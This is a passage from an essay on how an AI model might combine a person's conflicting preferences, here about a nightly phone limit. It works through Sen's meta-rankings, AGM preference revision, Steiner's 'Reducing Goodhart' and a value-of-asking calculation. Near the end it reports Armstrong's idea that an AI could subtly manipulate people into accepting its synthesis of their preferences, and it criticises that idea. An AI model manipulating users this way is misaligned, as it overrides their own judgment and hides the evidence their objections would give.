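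Suppose that last month Ruth watched for 120 minutes on 24 evenings, 60 minutes on five and 30 minutes on one, with all three lengths available every time. When the assistant asks, she confirms only her choices on the 60-minute evenings. Those five choices all favour 60 minutes, so 60 counts as better than 120 or 30. The assistant doesn't need to weight her first-order and second-order preferences or put them on a common scale.

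If Ruth had watched for 120 minutes every night and confirmed none of those choices, Ferreira's method would leave no choices to work from. He accepts this. When a smoker always smokes but says she would want herself to stop, he thinks an observer should not judge which is better for her. He suggests that a government leave smoking legal and offer free medical help to those who want to quit. A government can do both, but Ruth's phone can have only one limit tonight. His method can discard evidence from Ruth's behaviour, but we can't use it to work out how good an early night would be for someone who has never had one.

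The result also depends on when the observer asks. Norah loves the theatre, but after a night of heavy drinking she says she wouldn't want to go today. A friend who took that as her general view would wrongly leave her at home the following week. Ferreira proposes evaluating a policy at the time it applies, because he wants to know what is good for a person by her own judgment at that time. For a phone limit, that could mean asking Ruth at one in the morning, when she might happily confirm that she wants to watch videos. He also proposes improving the conditions under which people answer, by giving them information, wording the question in several ways and reminding them of later consequences. Ruth's answers would then be closer to a reflective preference, though someone else would have chosen the conditions.

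### Ranking rankings, and revising them

In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen proposed a way to compare preferences without using scores. A person's preferences over some options form a ranking, and she can also rank the rankings she might have. Sen called this ranking of rankings a meta-ranking. For example, someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian food more" ranks a ranking she doesn't have above the one she has.

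Ruth craves 120 minutes most, then 60, then 30. A strict ranking would reverse this order, and a moderate one would put 60 first, then 30, then 120. She might most like to have the moderate ranking, then the strict one, then the one that matches her craving. If the assistant acts on her favourite ranking, it allows 60 minutes. Her meta-ranking also implies something a single ideal ranking would not, which is that she would rather be strict than stay as she is if she can't become moderate.

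Sen was interested in cases where people do better by acting on preferences they don't have. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners is better off confessing, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither confesses than if both do. If both act as though they preferred to keep quiet if the other does, both get a lighter sentence, which is better even by their actual, selfish preferences.

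But a meta-ranking doesn't determine when to act on the ranking at the top. Ruth may wish she had moderate tastes without wanting anyone to treat her tonight as if she did. A meta-ranking also requires far more opinions than people have. Three options can be ranked in six ways, but ten can be ranked in more than 3.6 million. Ferreira adds that economists usually assume a single, stable meta-ranking, whereas people's views of their own choices can change.

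*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) requires much less from the person. It builds on Sen's suggestion and on the logic of belief revision, which studies how to accept new information while giving up as few old beliefs as possible. In the paper's model, a person accepts a new preference that conflicts with her existing ranking. The new preference might be a moral commitment or a second-order preference. She decides what to give up by ordering the comparisons in her old ranking by how much she wants to keep each one.

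Suppose Ruth's craving leads her to prefer 120 minutes to 60 and 60 to 30, but she then accepts that 30 is better than 120. She can't keep both of her original preferences, because together with the new one they would form a cycle. If she is more attached to preferring 60 to 30, her new ranking is 60, 30, 120. If she is more attached to preferring 120 to 60, it is 30, 120, 60. If she is equally attached to both, she gives up both and keeps only the new preference.

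Here, as in Armstrong's 2016 rule, the new preference always takes priority, but it replaces only what it contradicts. Ruth has said half an hour is better than two hours, but she may not have meant that less is always better.

Changing her mind more than once creates a difficulty. Suppose she ranks her evening activities, from most to least preferred, as videos, a television series, a novel and sleep. She is most attached to preferring videos to the series, then the series to the novel, and least attached to preferring the novel to sleep. She then accepts two new preferences, for sleep over videos and for the novel over videos.

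If she accepts the preference about sleep first, she stops preferring the novel to sleep, and her ranking becomes sleep, videos, series, novel. When she then accepts that the novel is better than videos, she stops preferring the series to the novel and ends with sleep, novel, videos, series. If she accepts the same two preferences in the opposite order, she ends with novel, sleep, videos, series. An assistant that learned both preferences could therefore recommend either sleep or the novel, depending on which preference it learned first.

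In cases like this, a condition that Haret and Wallner call coordination fails. Roughly, it requires that a later preference not rule out a combination of old comparisons that the earlier one left possible. They prove that when the condition holds, revising in stages fits with revising all at once. An assistant could also keep a record of everything Ruth has told it and start again from her original ranking each time. The order in which she stated her preferences would then not matter, but she would still need to say which comparisons she most wants to keep.

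### When people choose how to be modelled

If each rule has defects, Ruth could choose one herself. Steiner takes an approach of this kind in his series of posts *Reducing Goodhart*. He argues that a person's preferences belong to the models that people, or an AI, use to make sense of her, and are not fixed facts about her. One observer can say that a reluctant addict wants heroin and another that he doesn't, without disagreeing about anything he has done or felt. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to become a bad one when people make it a target. In Steiner's version, pushing the world hard towards what is best on one interpretation of human values will often be bad on others.

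An AI therefore has to choose a model of the person. According to *Goodhart*, one of the posts in the series, this choice "should look like learning about how humans want to be modeled". If Ruth says, "When I'm exhausted, don't take my taps too seriously," the assistant should give her taps less weight then. If she says her late nights are the real her, it should give her late-night taps more weight.

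This respects people's own ideas about themselves better than a rule that is the same for everyone. The trouble is that Ruth's wish about how to be modelled is one more preference, and the assistant needs some model of her to work out what it is. Suppose that at breakfast she wants the weight on endorsement, $w$, to be 0.8, and at one in the morning she wants it to be 0.2. The assistant uses its current $w$ to decide how much her breakfast opinion counts, so the next value is

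$$w' = 0.8\,w + 0.2\,(1-w) = 0.2 + 0.6\,w.$$

If it starts by giving weight only to her night-time self ($w = 0$), one round gives $w = 0.2$ and a limit of 120 minutes. If it starts with only her breakfast self ($w = 1$), one round gives $w = 0.8$ and a limit of 30 minutes. After many rounds, both starting points lead to $w = 0.5$ and a limit of 60 minutes, so the designer's first guess may not matter if the process runs long enough.

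But this happens only because the assistant takes an average at every step. If it instead always adopted the opinion of whichever self currently has more weight, any starting value below 0.5 would lead to 0.2 and any value above 0.5 would lead to 0.8. Both results are stable, and in each case the self with more weight approves. Ruth's approval of the final rule can't show that it was the right one, because she would also have approved of the other.

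Somebody therefore has to choose the first rule without getting the answer from Ruth. Armstrong acknowledges that his procedure constructs a person's utility function rather than discovering it, and he hopes that the many arbitrary choices involved will all lead to adequate results. He also warns designers to notice when they are substituting their own views for the user's. Such substitution may be unavoidable, because most people have never thought about how to combine their preferences.

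### Acting on a result or asking again

An assistant could also postpone its final choice of rule. Suppose it thinks the right weight on Ruth's endorsement is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

| Weight on endorsement | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Average | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

If the assistant has to act now, 60 minutes is best on average. It is at most 1.2 points worse than whichever option turns out to be best, whereas 120 minutes could be 5 points worse and 30 minutes could be 4. If the assistant could learn the right weight first, it could expect 7.2 points instead of 6.5. So it should ask Ruth as long as the question would annoy her by less than about 0.7 points. One good answer might also be useful for months, which makes asking more worthwhile.

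A designer who makes an assistant uncertain about the weight is still choosing a rule, by setting probabilities instead of a single weight. An assistant that averages over the three weights does exactly what it would do if it were sure the weight was 0.5. But its uncertainty gives it a reason to keep listening, which it wouldn't have if it treated its synthesis as final.

A commenter on Steiner's 2019 post proposed that the AI find all the reasonable interpretations of what people have told it, construct cases where those interpretations disagree, and ask people about these cases until few interpretations remain. Steiner replied that people's answers to unfamiliar questions are often contradictory and poorly thought out, so he wouldn't trust them to settle what an AI should do with the distant future.

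His worry is less serious for a phone limit. Ruth has spent hundreds of evenings with her phone and can see the results of an answer within a day. She can say whether last Tuesday's limit was too strict, even if she probably can't say what weight her endorsement should have. Asking about particular evenings also avoids relying on a rule she approved before seeing what she would have to give up, which was the weakness of the endorsements in the axiom experiments. The assistant should ask at more than one time of day, because otherwise her answers may reflect only when it asked. It also needs the safeguards against leading questions described earlier.

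Acting on a synthesis makes more sense when the person can't be asked or the stakes are lopsided. Armstrong argues that even a poor approximation would avoid the worst outcomes. He imagines an AI that ends all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Almost everyone has strong preferences against this, so any reasonable way of combining their preferences would rule it out. Similarly, every rule in this section would stop an app from keeping Ruth awake until dawn if she neither wanted nor endorsed staying up. In his 2016 post, Armstrong also wanted the AI to be conservative and stay close to the meta-preferences that people feel most strongly about.

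The rules disagree most in intermediate cases, where the stakes are often low enough for the assistant to try something and let Ruth change it. Armstrong expects that people told "This is what you really prefer" will tend to answer "No!" simply because a machine said it. He suggests involving them in building the synthesis, and even considers letting an AI that has a fairly safe synthesis subtly manipulate them into accepting it. Most people would object to having their preferences changed this way, and the manipulation would destroy the evidence their objections provide. If Ruth rejects a 60-minute limit, she may be annoyed at being managed, or the limit may be wrong for her. The assistant could show her how it arrived at the figure and let her set her own. If she also chooses 60, she was probably objecting to being told what limit to use.
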